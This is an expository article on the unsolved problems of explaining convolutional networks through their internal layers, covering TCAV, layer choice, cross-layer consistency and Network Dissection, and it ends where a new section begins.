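# Explaining deep convolutional networks through their internal layers: the unsolved problems

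## What a layer holds and how it is turned into an explanation

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, turns an image into a prediction by passing it through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. The prediction may be a label for a photograph, a diagnosis from a scan or the outline of a pedestrian. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) date the dominance of CNNs in computer vision to roughly 2012 to 2020 in their Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*. Transformers, a different kind of network, have since replaced CNNs in much of computer vision, but CNNs remain in wide use, and researchers developed most methods for explaining vision models on them.

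A training algorithm determines what each layer holds by adjusting the network's weights, often millions of them, until the predictions match the labels on example images. The finished network comes with no account of why it works, which explanation methods are meant to supply. Many of these methods describe what is in a single layer in familiar words ("this part responds to stripes") and present the description as a reason for the prediction. How good a reason it is depends on what the layer holds and on what happens before and after it.

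### From pixels to a grid of activations

For example, a small classifier might receive a colour image of 32×32 pixels and return ten scores, one for each class, including zebra. The image enters as 32×32×3 numbers because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

The first layer is a convolution, with the sizes that Li and colleagues use in their lecture. It has six filters, each a 5×5×3 block of weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 numbers beneath them, and adds the products and a constant to get one activation. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. A filter five pixels wide fits into a row of 32 pixels in 28 positions, so each filter produces a 28×28 map of activations, called a channel, and the six filters produce six channels. In general, a convolutional layer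 outputs a grid of height H, width W and C channels, and a simple function then usually sets negative activations to zero.

A filter always spans every channel of its input, so the filters of the next convolution are 5×5×6 blocks, and each new channel can use all six existing channels. After training, first-layer filters often detect edges at some angle or opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to detect larger structures such as eyes or letters.

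The small classifier has pooling layers between its convolutions, which divide each channel into 2×2 squares and keep only the largest activation in each. Pooling halves the height and width but doesn't change the number of channels. Each remaining activation depends on a larger piece of the image, called its receptive field.

| Layer | Output grid (H×W×C) | Activations | Receptive field (pixels per side) |
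|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 32×32×3 | 3,072 | 1 |
| Convolution, six 5×5 filters | 28×28×6 | 4,704 | 5 |
| Pooling, 2×2 | 14×14×6 | 1,176 | 6 |
| Convolution, ten 5×5 filters | 10×10×10 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Pooling, 2×2 | 5×5×10 | 250 | 16 |
| Convolution, sixteen 3×3 filters | 3×3×16 | 144 | 24 |
| Weighted sums | 10 class scores | 10 | 32 |

The last column follows from a rule derived in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019). A layer with a filter or pooling square k wide adds (k − 1) × j pixels to the receptive field, where j is the product of the step sizes of all earlier layers. The second convolution has k = 5, and j = 2 because the pooling before it moves in steps of two, so the layer adds 4 × 2 = 8 pixels and widens the field from 6 to 14.

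In networks of practical size, the receptive field grows to nearly the width of the image, and in deeper ones well beyond it. Araujo, Norris and Sim give a width of 212 pixels for the last convolutional stage of VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, two standard classifiers that usually take images 224 pixels wide. An activation near the end of ResNet-50 can therefore, in principle, depend on any pixel in the image. In practice, pixels near the middle of the field have more influence because more routes lead from them to the activation. Two successive 3×3 convolutions, for example, give a 5×5 field in which the centre pixel reaches the output by nine routes and a corner pixel by only one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, and that only a fraction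 of the field has much influence.

ResNet-50 also has skip connections, which the small classifier lacks. A skip connection adds the input of a few convolutions to their output, so a block with input a outputs a + F(a), where F stands for the convolutions. Each activation after the addition is the sum of two numbers with different receptive fields. If both fields have the same centre, the receptive field of the sum is the larger of the two.

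### Cutting the network in two

To explain a layer is to cut the network at that layer. Call the whole network f, the part up to and including the chosen layer g, and everything after it h. Then for an image x

f(x) = h(g(x)).

Cut the small classifier after its second convolution, and g turns an image into 1,000 activations while h turns 1,000 activations into ten scores. (With skip connections the cut has to fall where all the routes have joined. Inside a block, part of the signal goes around the layer, and h cannot be computed from that layer's activations alone.)

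A layer's 1,000 activations alone explain neither g nor h. Suppose we show the network a few thousand pictures and find that channel 7 of the ten is strong whenever there are stripes. This describes what g produces, but not how g computes it from six earlier channels through 150 weights. It also leaves out h, because the zebra score might rise, fall or stay the same as channel 7 gets stronger. Suppose instead we measure how the zebra score changes with channel 7 and find a steep rise. This is a finding about h, but it doesn't help us understand how the network recognizes zebras unless we also have some idea what channel 7 responds to.

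Moving the cut to a later layer narrows the gap between the layer and the class score but widens the gap between the pixels and the layer. At the last convolution, h is only a set of weighted sums, which are easy to read, but g is nearly the whole network. After the first convolution, g is the simple part and h is nearly the whole network. Most methods have to explain an existing network without changing its design. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) try to close both gaps by building a new kind of network, in which a concept at any layer can be traced forward to its share of the class score and back to the pixels that produced it.

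### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

The best-known attempt to relate a human concept to a network's internal layers is *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). The paper examines, for example, how much stripes matter to a trained network's prediction of "zebra" when the network was never trained to recognise stripes.

The user first collects pictures that show the concept, say striped objects, and a second set of random pictures. Both sets go through g, and each picture becomes a list of activations. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart: it finds a vector v and a constant b such that

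v · g(x) + b > 0 for striped pictures, and ≤ 0 for the others,

as nearly as the data allow. The vector v, scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. It stands at right angles to the boundary between the groups and points to the striped side. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, get a very similar vector without training a classifier. They take the average activations of the concept pictures, subtract the average over all the pictures, and arrive on average 46 times faster.

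A CAV has one weight for every activation in the layer, not one for every channel. In the small classifier, cut as before, it has 1,000 weights, so "stripes at the upper left" and "stripes at the lower right" use different weights. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 it has 100,352, and Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted their vectors with 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones. With so many more dimensions than pictures, some boundary nearly always separates the two groups, whatever pictures they contain. Kim and colleagues noted that even a random set of pictures yields a CAV, so they retrain the vector, typically 500 times, against fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

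Those scores come from h. For a class k, let hₖ be the part of h that returns the score of that class. The directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [hₖ(g(x) + εv) − hₖ(g(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(g(x)) · v

is the rate at which the class score changes when the activations of image x move a tiny step along the CAV. If S(x) is positive, a little more "stripedness" in the layer would raise the zebra score of that image. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images for which this is so:

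TCAV score = (number of images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class k).

The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives. Four zebra pictures with derivatives of 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4 give a score of 0.75, because three of the four are positive. Four pictures with derivatives of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −5 give the same score. In the first case the average derivative is 0.15, and stripes on the whole push towards zebra. In the second it is about −1.24, and stripes have almost no effect on three pictures but count heavily against zebra in the fourth. Kim and colleagues mention this and note that a measure could take size into account, but counting signs became standard.

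The score thus combines v, which comes from the output of g, with the gradient, which comes from h. This is an advance on a finding about channel 7 alone, but it still does not show how g came to represent stripes. The derivative also describes only a tiny step, so it may not predict how the score would change if the stripes were gone. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) adds that people want to understand the model, while a CAV describes only one layer of it.

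### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be convincing but wrong about the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote about language models, but their terms apply equally well to images. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. They worried about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with the model's reasoning, and mistakes that explanation for the reasoning.

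Jacovi and Goldberg argue against having people judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. There is also evidence that people judge poorly by looking. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was right. Tests on photographs without captions showed roughly whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores agreed. They then gave 50 people saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction. People identified the more important cue 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

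Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some maps look plausible even though they don't depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps each time. Maps from Guided Backprop, a method that follows the gradient back to the pixels and drops its negative parts on the way, stayed the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, and seemed plausible because a bird's outline looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird". Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap out of a layer's channels, did change with the weights. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

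A map can also look absurd and still be faithful to the network. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) trained networks to classify items of clothing pasted onto photographs. In some training sets, a coloured square in the corner gave away the class up to 95% of the time. A network trained on such pictures relies on the square, so a faithful map highlights it. Other networks were trained to keep their attributions (the scores for how much each pixel contributed) on the clothing. The share of attribution that fell there rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy when the square or other giveaway was no longer tied to the class rose by 1.6 points at most. Training on pictures of the clothing alone raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the look of the maps less. These are small artificial images, and real biases are messier, but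 an explanation that can be made to look better without much improving the network is weak evidence of what the network does.

Tests of faithfulness should not depend on whether an explanation looks right. The usual tests intervene in the system and measure the effect, and what they check depends on where they intervene. *FACE* (2025) describes a test that removes the most important concepts from a layer's activations and records how far accuracy falls, which checks h. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) masks regions of the image and records whether the concept's score responds, which checks g, the route from the image to the concept. Its results differed between concepts, even within a single system. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. They argue that every explanation simplifies, so none will be strictly faithful, and that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation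 is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

### The steps of an explanation

Concluding from a single layer that a network classified an image as a zebra because of its stripes takes five steps, and a mistake in any one of them is enough to invalidate the conclusion.

1. Choose a layer. The same concept can get a different score one layer further on, in which case the result depends on a choice that the explanation does not mention.

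2. Choose a unit in it: a channel, a direction such as a CAV, or a feature from a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder. The unit may be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, or it may be one the network could lose without harm, two hazards described by Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*.

3. Match the unit to a human concept. A vector labelled "striped" may encode red as well, and as Nicolson and colleagues point out, its TCAV score then mixes the effects of both.

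4. Show where in the image the concept applies. Nearly all methods assume that a position in the grid stands for the same position in the picture, according to Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, and receptive fields of several hundred pixels make that a risky assumption.

5. Show that the network uses it. A classifier trained on a layer's activations may pick up a correlation that h ignores, a warning repeated by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*.

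## Choosing which layer to explain

ResNet-50 has sixteen blocks of convolutions, and a user can cut it into g and h after any of them, but the choice can decide the result. Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs for "striped" at several depths in a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. At the second-to-last block, the TCAV scores indicated that stripes count in favour of "tiger" and "leopard", but at earlier blocks they indicated that stripes make no difference. The CAVs distinguished striped pictures from others with more than 96% accuracy at every depth, so their accuracy was no reason to trust one block over another.

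### What changes with depth

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on each layer's activations to predict the image's class, without changing the network. In ResNet-50, they put a probe after each block and averaged each channel over its spatial positions, so the probe received one number per channel.

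| Stage of ResNet-50 | Blocks | Channels | Probe error after first block | Probe error after last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. After that, the error fell at every block but one, where it rose from 76% to 77%. Later probes receive more input values, which may explain part of the fall. But the error also dropped from 77% to 51% within the third stage, where the number of channels doesn't change.

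A weighted sum can pick out the class more easily in deeper layers, but those layers don't contain more information about it. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it can lose information about the image but never add any. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw bytes of the file. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph lets a person recognise the lion in time to get away. Training optimises this ease of classification directly only at the last layer, and Alain and Bengio were surprised at how regularly the earlier layers improved as a by-product.

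A CAV also comes from a linear classifier, so it is easier to fit at some depths than at others, and the best depth varies with the concept. Nicolson and colleagues found that accuracy tends to rise towards the end of the network, though their classifiers could recognise plain colours at every layer. In a network for diagnosing skin cancer, accuracy was higher in earlier layers for "dark corners" and "dark borders", two concepts that describe the frame of the picture rather than the skin. This is probably because later layers keep less detail about position.

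A CAV's content, as well as its accuracy, may change between layers. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that strongly activate the "car" CAV at successive blocks of ResNet-50. The images for earlier blocks contained box-like shapes but nothing recognisable as a car, while those for later blocks contained whole sections of cars. Single channels show a similar shift from colours and textures to objects. The researchers suspect that CAVs with the same label represent different components of the concept at different depths. If so, two layers can give different scores for "car" that are both correct, because the scores measure different things.

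### How skip connections blur the layers

Because each ResNet block adds its result to its input, contributions from successive blocks accumulate. Leaving aside the function that sets negative sums to zero, the output after three blocks within a stage is

a + F₁(a) + F₂(a₁) + F₃(a₂),

where a is the input to the first block and a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the first and second. Whatever the first block contributed is still in the sum after the third, unless a later block cancels it. A probe that finds stripes after the third block is therefore no evidence that the third block does anything with stripes.

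Alain and Bengio raised the question of whether successive ResNet blocks gradually refine one representation or replace it. Their results are compatible with refinement, since probe error usually falls by a few points per block. The largest single drop, from 0.51 to 0.41, comes at the entry to the fourth stage, where the network halves the grid and doubles the channels. But the error barely changes at the entries to the second and third stages, so stage boundaries do not reliably mark a new representation. A probe measures only how separable the classes are, and they can be equally separable in two quite different representations.

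Researchers who study transformers, which also have skip connections throughout, have proposed ways to distinguish where a concept forms from where it is merely present. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) fits a probe at every layer and picks the layer where the average score of the concept's examples rises most steeply, provided the probe's accuracy there is close to the best. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) criticises the common habits of probing the final layer or trying many layers and reporting the best. It follows the concept's direction from layer to layer and picks the point where the direction settles. The two rules can pick different layers, since a direction can keep turning after the steepest rise in score. Neither rule transfers easily to CNNs. A transformer normally has the same number of activations at every layer, but ResNet-50 changes its grid and channels between stages,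 and there is no obvious way to measure the angle between a direction with 1,024 channels and one with 2,048.

### Why a direction does not carry over to the next layer

If the "striped" directions in two layers were equivalent, it wouldn't matter which of them a user tested. Nicolson and colleagues worked out what equivalence would require. Let φ be the part of the network between the two layers, so that it turns the earlier activations a into the later activations φ(a). A vector u in the earlier layer and a vector v in the later one are consistent if, for every image,

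φ(a + u) = φ(a) + v.

Adding u early then gives the rest of the network exactly the same input as adding v late.

The function that sets negative activations to zero, called the ReLU, is enough to prevent this. Take a single activation and let u be 2:

| Activation a | ReLU(a) | ReLU(a + 2) | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A consistent v would have to equal 0, 1 and 2 at once. Smaller steps, even the tiny ones TCAV uses, don't fix this. Adding 0.02 to −3 still doesn't change the output, while adding it to 1 changes the output by 0.02.

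The general result is that consistent vectors exist if and only if φ has the form

φ(a) = p(a) + Ma + b,

where M is a non-zero matrix, b is a constant and p is periodic along u, which means that p(a + u) = p(a) for every a. The proof starts from the requirement that φ(a + u) − φ(a) equal the same v for every a. The derivative of a constant is zero, so φ must have the same slope at a + u as at a. A function whose slope repeats with every step of u is the sum of a repeating part and a linear part. The step leaves p unchanged and adds Mu to the rest, so v = Mu, and this must not be zero.

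For a single activation, φ(a) = 3a + sin(2πa) meets the condition when u = 1, because adding 1 to a leaves the sine unchanged and always raises the output by 3. It fails when u = 0.5, because the output rises by 1.5 from a = 0 but falls by 0.5 from a = 0.25.

A purely linear φ satisfies the theorem for any u that M does not map to zero, but ordinary classifiers have ReLUs between their convolutions. Nicolson and colleagues accept that a network could in principle approximate the periodic form, but they think its period is unlikely to coincide with a CAV.

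The theorem sets a strict standard, an exact match on every image, and TCAV needs much less than that. Write h₁ for the part of the network after the earlier layer and h₂ for the part after the later one, each returning the score of the class in question. By the chain rule,

∇h₁(a) · u = ∇h₂(φ(a)) · J(a)u,

where J(a) is the matrix of derivatives of φ at a. Testing u in the earlier layer thus amounts to testing the vector J(a)u in the later layer, a vector that can differ from image to image. The later layer's own CAV is one fixed vector. Since the TCAV score counts only signs, the two layers still get the same score whenever the signs match, and they may match on nearly every image. The theorem explains how layers can disagree but leaves open how often they do.

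Nicolson and colleagues measured how inconsistent real vectors are across layers. In ResNet-50, they added a small multiple of the "striped" CAV at one layer, ran the activations forward to a later layer, and compared the result with adding a "striped" CAV there. The mismatch was smaller than with random vectors, so the two CAVs have something in common. They then searched for the later-layer vector with the smallest possible mismatch. Its mismatch was smaller than the ordinary CAV's but still not zero, which suggests that these layers have no consistent pair of vectors.

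### Measuring disagreement between layers

On photographs, nobody knows how much stripes should matter to "tiger", so a disagreement between layers doesn't show which one is misleading. Nicolson and colleagues therefore built Elements, a dataset of artificial images. In the standard version, each image contains four objects, each with one of six colours, five shapes and three textures (solid, spots or diagonal stripes). The objects also vary in size, brightness and position. The classes are combinations, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and one image can belong to several. Because there is a class for every combination, a network can hardly be accurate without using colour, shape and texture correctly. Their network, with six convolutional layers, reached 99.98% accuracy on new images, so there are good grounds for saying how each concept should affect each class.

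For the class "solid red squares", the shape "cross" had a positive score in the fourth convolutional layer and a negative one in the fifth. Classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer tested, so both layers encode shape. By the definition of the class, a cross is no reason to report a solid red square, so the positive score looks like the misleading one. With a network trained on photographs, there would be no such definition to check the scores against.

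The skin-cancer network provided such a case. Some of the pictures contain a ruler, and a network that treated rulers as a sign of cancer would be unsafe. The score for "ruler" indicated a positive influence on the malignancy diagnosis at one block and a negative influence at a later one. The CAVs at the two blocks differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers.

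To find out how common this is, they defined a consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class. If s is the share of layers whose TCAV score lies above the level that random CAVs produce, usually about 0.5, then

consistency = |2(s − 0.5)|.

The result is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a six-to-two split gives 0.5.

| | Elements | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
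|---|---|---|
| Concept–class pairs | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The means are fairly reassuring. A consistency of 0.868 corresponds to about 93% of layers on the majority side, so a layer picked at random will usually give the same result as most of the others. But in a minority of pairs, at least a quarter of the layers differ from the majority, and a user who has tested only one layer can't tell whether their pair is one of these. The ImageNet figures also cover only the eight blocks before the last one, so they don't show whether early layers agree with late ones. The measure counts only which side a score falls on, so it treats scores of 0.55 and 0.95 as full agreement.

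### Late layers as the default

Many users choose a layer near the output. Nicolson and colleagues did so for ResNet-50, partly because fitting vectors at every layer takes too much computation. They also reasoned that late activations contain less information irrelevant to the prediction, and that late layers represent more complex concepts.

The argument fails at the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50 and many similar networks, only averaging and weighted sums follow this layer, so the gradient of a class score is the same vector w for every image. The directional derivative w · v is then also the same for every image, so the TCAV score of a single CAV, which is the fraction of the class's images with a positive derivative, can only be 1 or 0. Nicolson and colleagues leave this layer out of their ImageNet and Elements tests for that reason, although the negative score for "ruler" came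 from it.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, treat the same fact as an advantage, because one dot product replaces a separate gradient calculation for each image. They propose using the result in place of separate scores for the last five layers. They measure agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference between their TCAV scores. Across four network architectures and five datasets, one of them text, agreement with the layer just before the final weighted sums was mostly above 0.75 for up to four layers back, and it fell with distance from the output.

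An agreement of 0.75 is modest, because it allows an average difference of 0.25, and a layer that scored an uninformative 0.5 for every concept would still reach at least 0.5. The tests also used only one kind of CAV, a difference between averages much like the one in FastCAV. Aslam and colleagues recommend this vector because its scores vary less from run to run than those of the usual classifier. Their shortcut is a reasonable way to save computation within the final block, but it doesn't justify ignoring earlier layers, where the agreement is weaker.

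### Testing several layers

The simplest remedy, which Nicolson and colleagues recommend, is to fit CAVs at several layers and report all the scores. This exposes cases such as "ruler" but doesn't resolve them, because the scores from most layers can be wrong, and the other layers might represent a different component of the concept.

Agreement between layers doesn't show that the scores are right, either. In the skin-cancer network, many of the medical concepts had similar TCAV scores at every layer, with the signs a dermatologist would expect. Yet the classifiers used to derive the CAVs were only 60 to 75% accurate, and CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any others. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the scores had no usable meaning. The CAVs for every layer came from the same pictures, so the layers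 were not independent tests, and a flaw in the pictures could affect them all in the same way.

### Letting the concept pick the layer

Colours may be easiest to locate in early layers and objects in late ones, which suggests choosing a layer separately for each concept. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) automates this choice. It attaches a small branch to an image classifier and trains the branch to imitate CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The branch takes the average of every channel at four depths (3,840 numbers in ResNet-50) and scores any concept the user can put into words, such as "blue feather".

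The method then ranks the four layers with a masking test. In each layer, it finds the twenty channels that contribute most to the concept score and replaces them one by one with the layer's average value. It uses the layer whose masking lowers the score most to show where the concept is.

Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the chosen regions with outlines drawn by people. They counted a hit when the overlap was more than halfway between that of a random region and a perfect one. With the top-ranked layer of ResNet-50, the hit rate was 14.9%, averaged over objects, parts, colours and materials. Two methods that match concepts to single channels had hit rates of 10.5% and 4.8%. When they instead used the outlines to pick the best of the four layers for each case, the rate was 24.7%. That comparison is a little unfair to the ranking, because picking the best layer case by case raises the hit rate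 even if no layer is generally better. Still, the ranking often misses a layer that would have worked. For colours, the rate was 4.4% with the top-ranked layer and 11.4% with the best one.

The ranking also identifies only the layer that the branch depends on most when it imitates CLIP's recognition of "blue feather". The classifier itself may make little use of blue feathers at that layer or any other. Kuroki and Yamasaki apply the same masking to the class score to measure how much a concept contributes to a prediction, but they do not use this measure to choose the layer. Their method is therefore better suited to finding a layer where a concept can be detected than one where it affects the classifier's prediction.

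### One vector for all layers

In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) try to remove the choice of layer by merging the CAVs of many layers into one. Those CAVs have different lengths, so a separate small network for each layer first compresses them to codes of the same length. A second network then pulls together the codes that belong to the same concept and pushes them away from the codes of random CAVs. Next, a fusion network combines the codes into one global code per concept. Decoders turn the global code back into a vector for each layer, and the user computes TCAV scores on these vectors as usual.

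The scores become much steadier across layers. For the concept "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, their standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019. But the fusion network is trained to minimise the sum of two penalties, one of which is the variance of the TCAV scores across layers, so the low variance isn't evidence that the classifier treats the concept similarly at every depth.

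The second penalty keeps the decoded vectors similar to those of the individual layers. He and colleagues report what happened to the scores for "striped" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet when they changed the recipe:

| Version | Mean score | Standard deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| GCAV, variance penalty weighted 3 to 1 | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| GCAV, equal weights | 0.841 | 0.172 |
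| GCAV, variance penalty weighted 1 to 3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| GCAV without the fusion step | 0.672 | 0.220 |

With equal weights, nearly all of the original disagreement between layers returns. Without the fusion step, where the variance penalty applies, the disagreement is greater than in ordinary TCAV, even though the codes have been aligned. When He and colleagues removed the similarity penalty, the scores went to about 0.5 in every layer, so the layers agreed almost perfectly but the scores carried no information about zebras.

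These results strongly suggest that the agreement comes mainly from the training. They don't contradict the consistency theorem, since GCAV gives each layer a different vector and matches only the scores, not the effects on the activations. If CAVs at different depths represent different components of a concept, the method hides a difference that a user might want to know about.

He and colleagues have other evidence in favour of the merged vector. The score for "dotted", which should have little to do with zebras, fell from 0.463 to 0.373 on average. The merged vector was also harder to manipulate. When they altered the "dotted" pictures so that their activations at one layer resembled those of striped pictures, the ordinary TCAV score at that layer jumped from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. This is a real benefit against attacks on a single layer, and an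 expected one, since the merged vector draws on many layers. But these tests don't show that the merged vector's scores are correct, because they all used photographs, for which the correct score is unknown. A dataset like Elements would allow a direct check of whether merging moves scores towards the right answer or just towards each other.

### Choosing the layer with the most faithful explanation

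One could also explain several layers and keep the one whose explanation best reproduces the network's output. *TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison. Its method compresses a layer's activations into at most 32 concepts, then rebuilds the activations from the concepts alone. The rest of the network runs on the rebuilt activations, and a "Faith" score averages a measure of accuracy and a measure of consistency to show how closely the outputs follow the original ones.

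At the deepest layer Akpudo and colleagues tested in ResNet-50, the scores for four kinds of animal were about 99%. The scores fell when they applied the method to shallower layers, both in ResNet-50 and in InceptionV3, another standard classifier. Increasing the number of concepts from 8 to 32 made little difference. Akpudo and colleagues conclude that features in deeper layers distinguish the classes more sharply and so yield better concepts.

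Alain and Bengio's probe results measure something different from the Faith score, although they seem to support this. A probe on a shallow layer must predict the class with a single weighted sum. The Faith score instead uses the network's own remaining layers to predict the class. Given intact activations, those layers reproduce the output exactly at any depth, because h(g(x)) = f(x). The score can therefore fall only if the rebuilt activations contain errors, so poor class separation alone cannot lower it.

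If features are the explanation, it must be that shallow activations are harder to summarise in a few concepts, which leads to larger errors. This is plausible because edges and textures vary more between positions than a dog's head does. Adding concepts has only a small effect, which is some evidence against this explanation, although 32 concepts may still be far too few.

Alternatively, the errors could start at the same size at every depth and grow on the way to the output. If each later block enlarged an error by 50%, an error introduced three blocks earlier would be 3.4 times as large at the output. Errors don't always grow, because ReLUs and pooling remove some of them. But if they do, the drop in the Faith score would reflect the distance to the output rather than the quality of the concepts.

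Two measurements would help distinguish these possibilities: the size of the error in the rebuilt activations at each layer, before the rest of the network runs, and the effect of adding random noise of that size to the intact activations. If noise of equal size does more damage when it enters earlier, at least part of the decline comes from the layers that follow. Akpudo and colleagues measured only how well the final outputs match, so their results fit both possibilities, and the higher scores of deep layers are not yet a good reason to prefer the concepts found there.

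## Choosing what to interpret inside a layer

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, and the simplest choice is to interpret each one separately. Another choice is to interpret directions, which combine several channels. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction learned from labelled pictures of one concept, while a dictionary is a large set of directions that an algorithm learns from unlabelled activations. Channels need no further training, so whether directions are worth learning depends on how well interpreting single channels works.

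### Matching channels to labelled images

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how closely single channels match human concepts. They merged five existing datasets into one called Broden, which has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

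The method treats each channel as a detector that marks part of an image. It runs all the images through the network and finds the value that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of grid positions. It then enlarges the channel's map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above that value. If M is the set of marked pixels and L the set of pixels labelled with a concept, the match between them is the intersection over union:

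IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

summed over all images that have labels of the same category. Suppose a channel marks 1,000 pixels, "wheel" covers 2,000, and 300 pixels belong to both. The union has 2,700 pixels, so the IoU is 0.11. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and if it passes for several concepts they keep only the best match. The score of a layer is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, or "unique detectors".

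A threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share only 8% of their pixels. But it can be impossible to reach for very common concepts. If a fifth of all pixels were black, a channel that marked only black pixels would score at most 0.005 / 0.2 = 0.025. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but ranked the networks in the same order, so the comparisons between networks are more reliable than the label of any one channel. A channel that detects something missing from Broden also counts as uninterpretable.

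People checked the labels for AlexNet, an early CNN with five convolutional layers. For each channel, they looked at 15 images with its strongest regions highlighted and judged whether the label described most of them. Among channels that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the labels in the fifth layer, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the labels, compared with 82% of those written by people, because Broden has few labels for such simple patterns.

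Colours and textures dominated the first two layers of AlexNet, and most detectors of objects and parts appeared in the fifth. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more than those trained to recognise objects, perhaps because recognising a scene such as a kitchen involves recognising several objects. More accurate networks did not always have more detectors. For example, batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors.

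### Rotating the axes

These detectors could exist even if channels were not special. If most directions in a layer matched some concept, channels would too, because each channel is a direction. Bau and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no difference between single units and random combinations of units.

To test this, they applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The rotation preserved all lengths and angles but made each new axis a mixture of the old channels. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. A longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks tested.

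The rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network can undo it:

h(Qᵀ Q g(x)) = h(g(x)).

The two versions of the layer therefore support exactly the same predictions, although one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. This rules out the idea that any direction is as interpretable as a channel and shows that a layer's usefulness for classification doesn't determine how interpretable its units are.

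Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a reason why features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, might line up with channels. The ReLU acts on each channel separately, so rotating the activations just before it would change what the network computes. They argue that this encourages alignment but doesn't guarantee it, and they call a set of axes favored in this way a privileged basis.

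Random directions are a weak baseline, though. In 256 dimensions, a random axis gives each channel a weight of about 1/16, so it mixes nearly all the channels in the layer. The experiment doesn't show whether a well-chosen combination of three or four channels would match a concept better than any single channel. It also doesn't show that each channel responds to only one concept, because the method uses only the top 0.5% of activations and keeps one label per channel. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) presents the rotation result alongside evidence that networks spread a concept over several neurons and use the same neuron for several concepts.

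### Why one channel responds to several things

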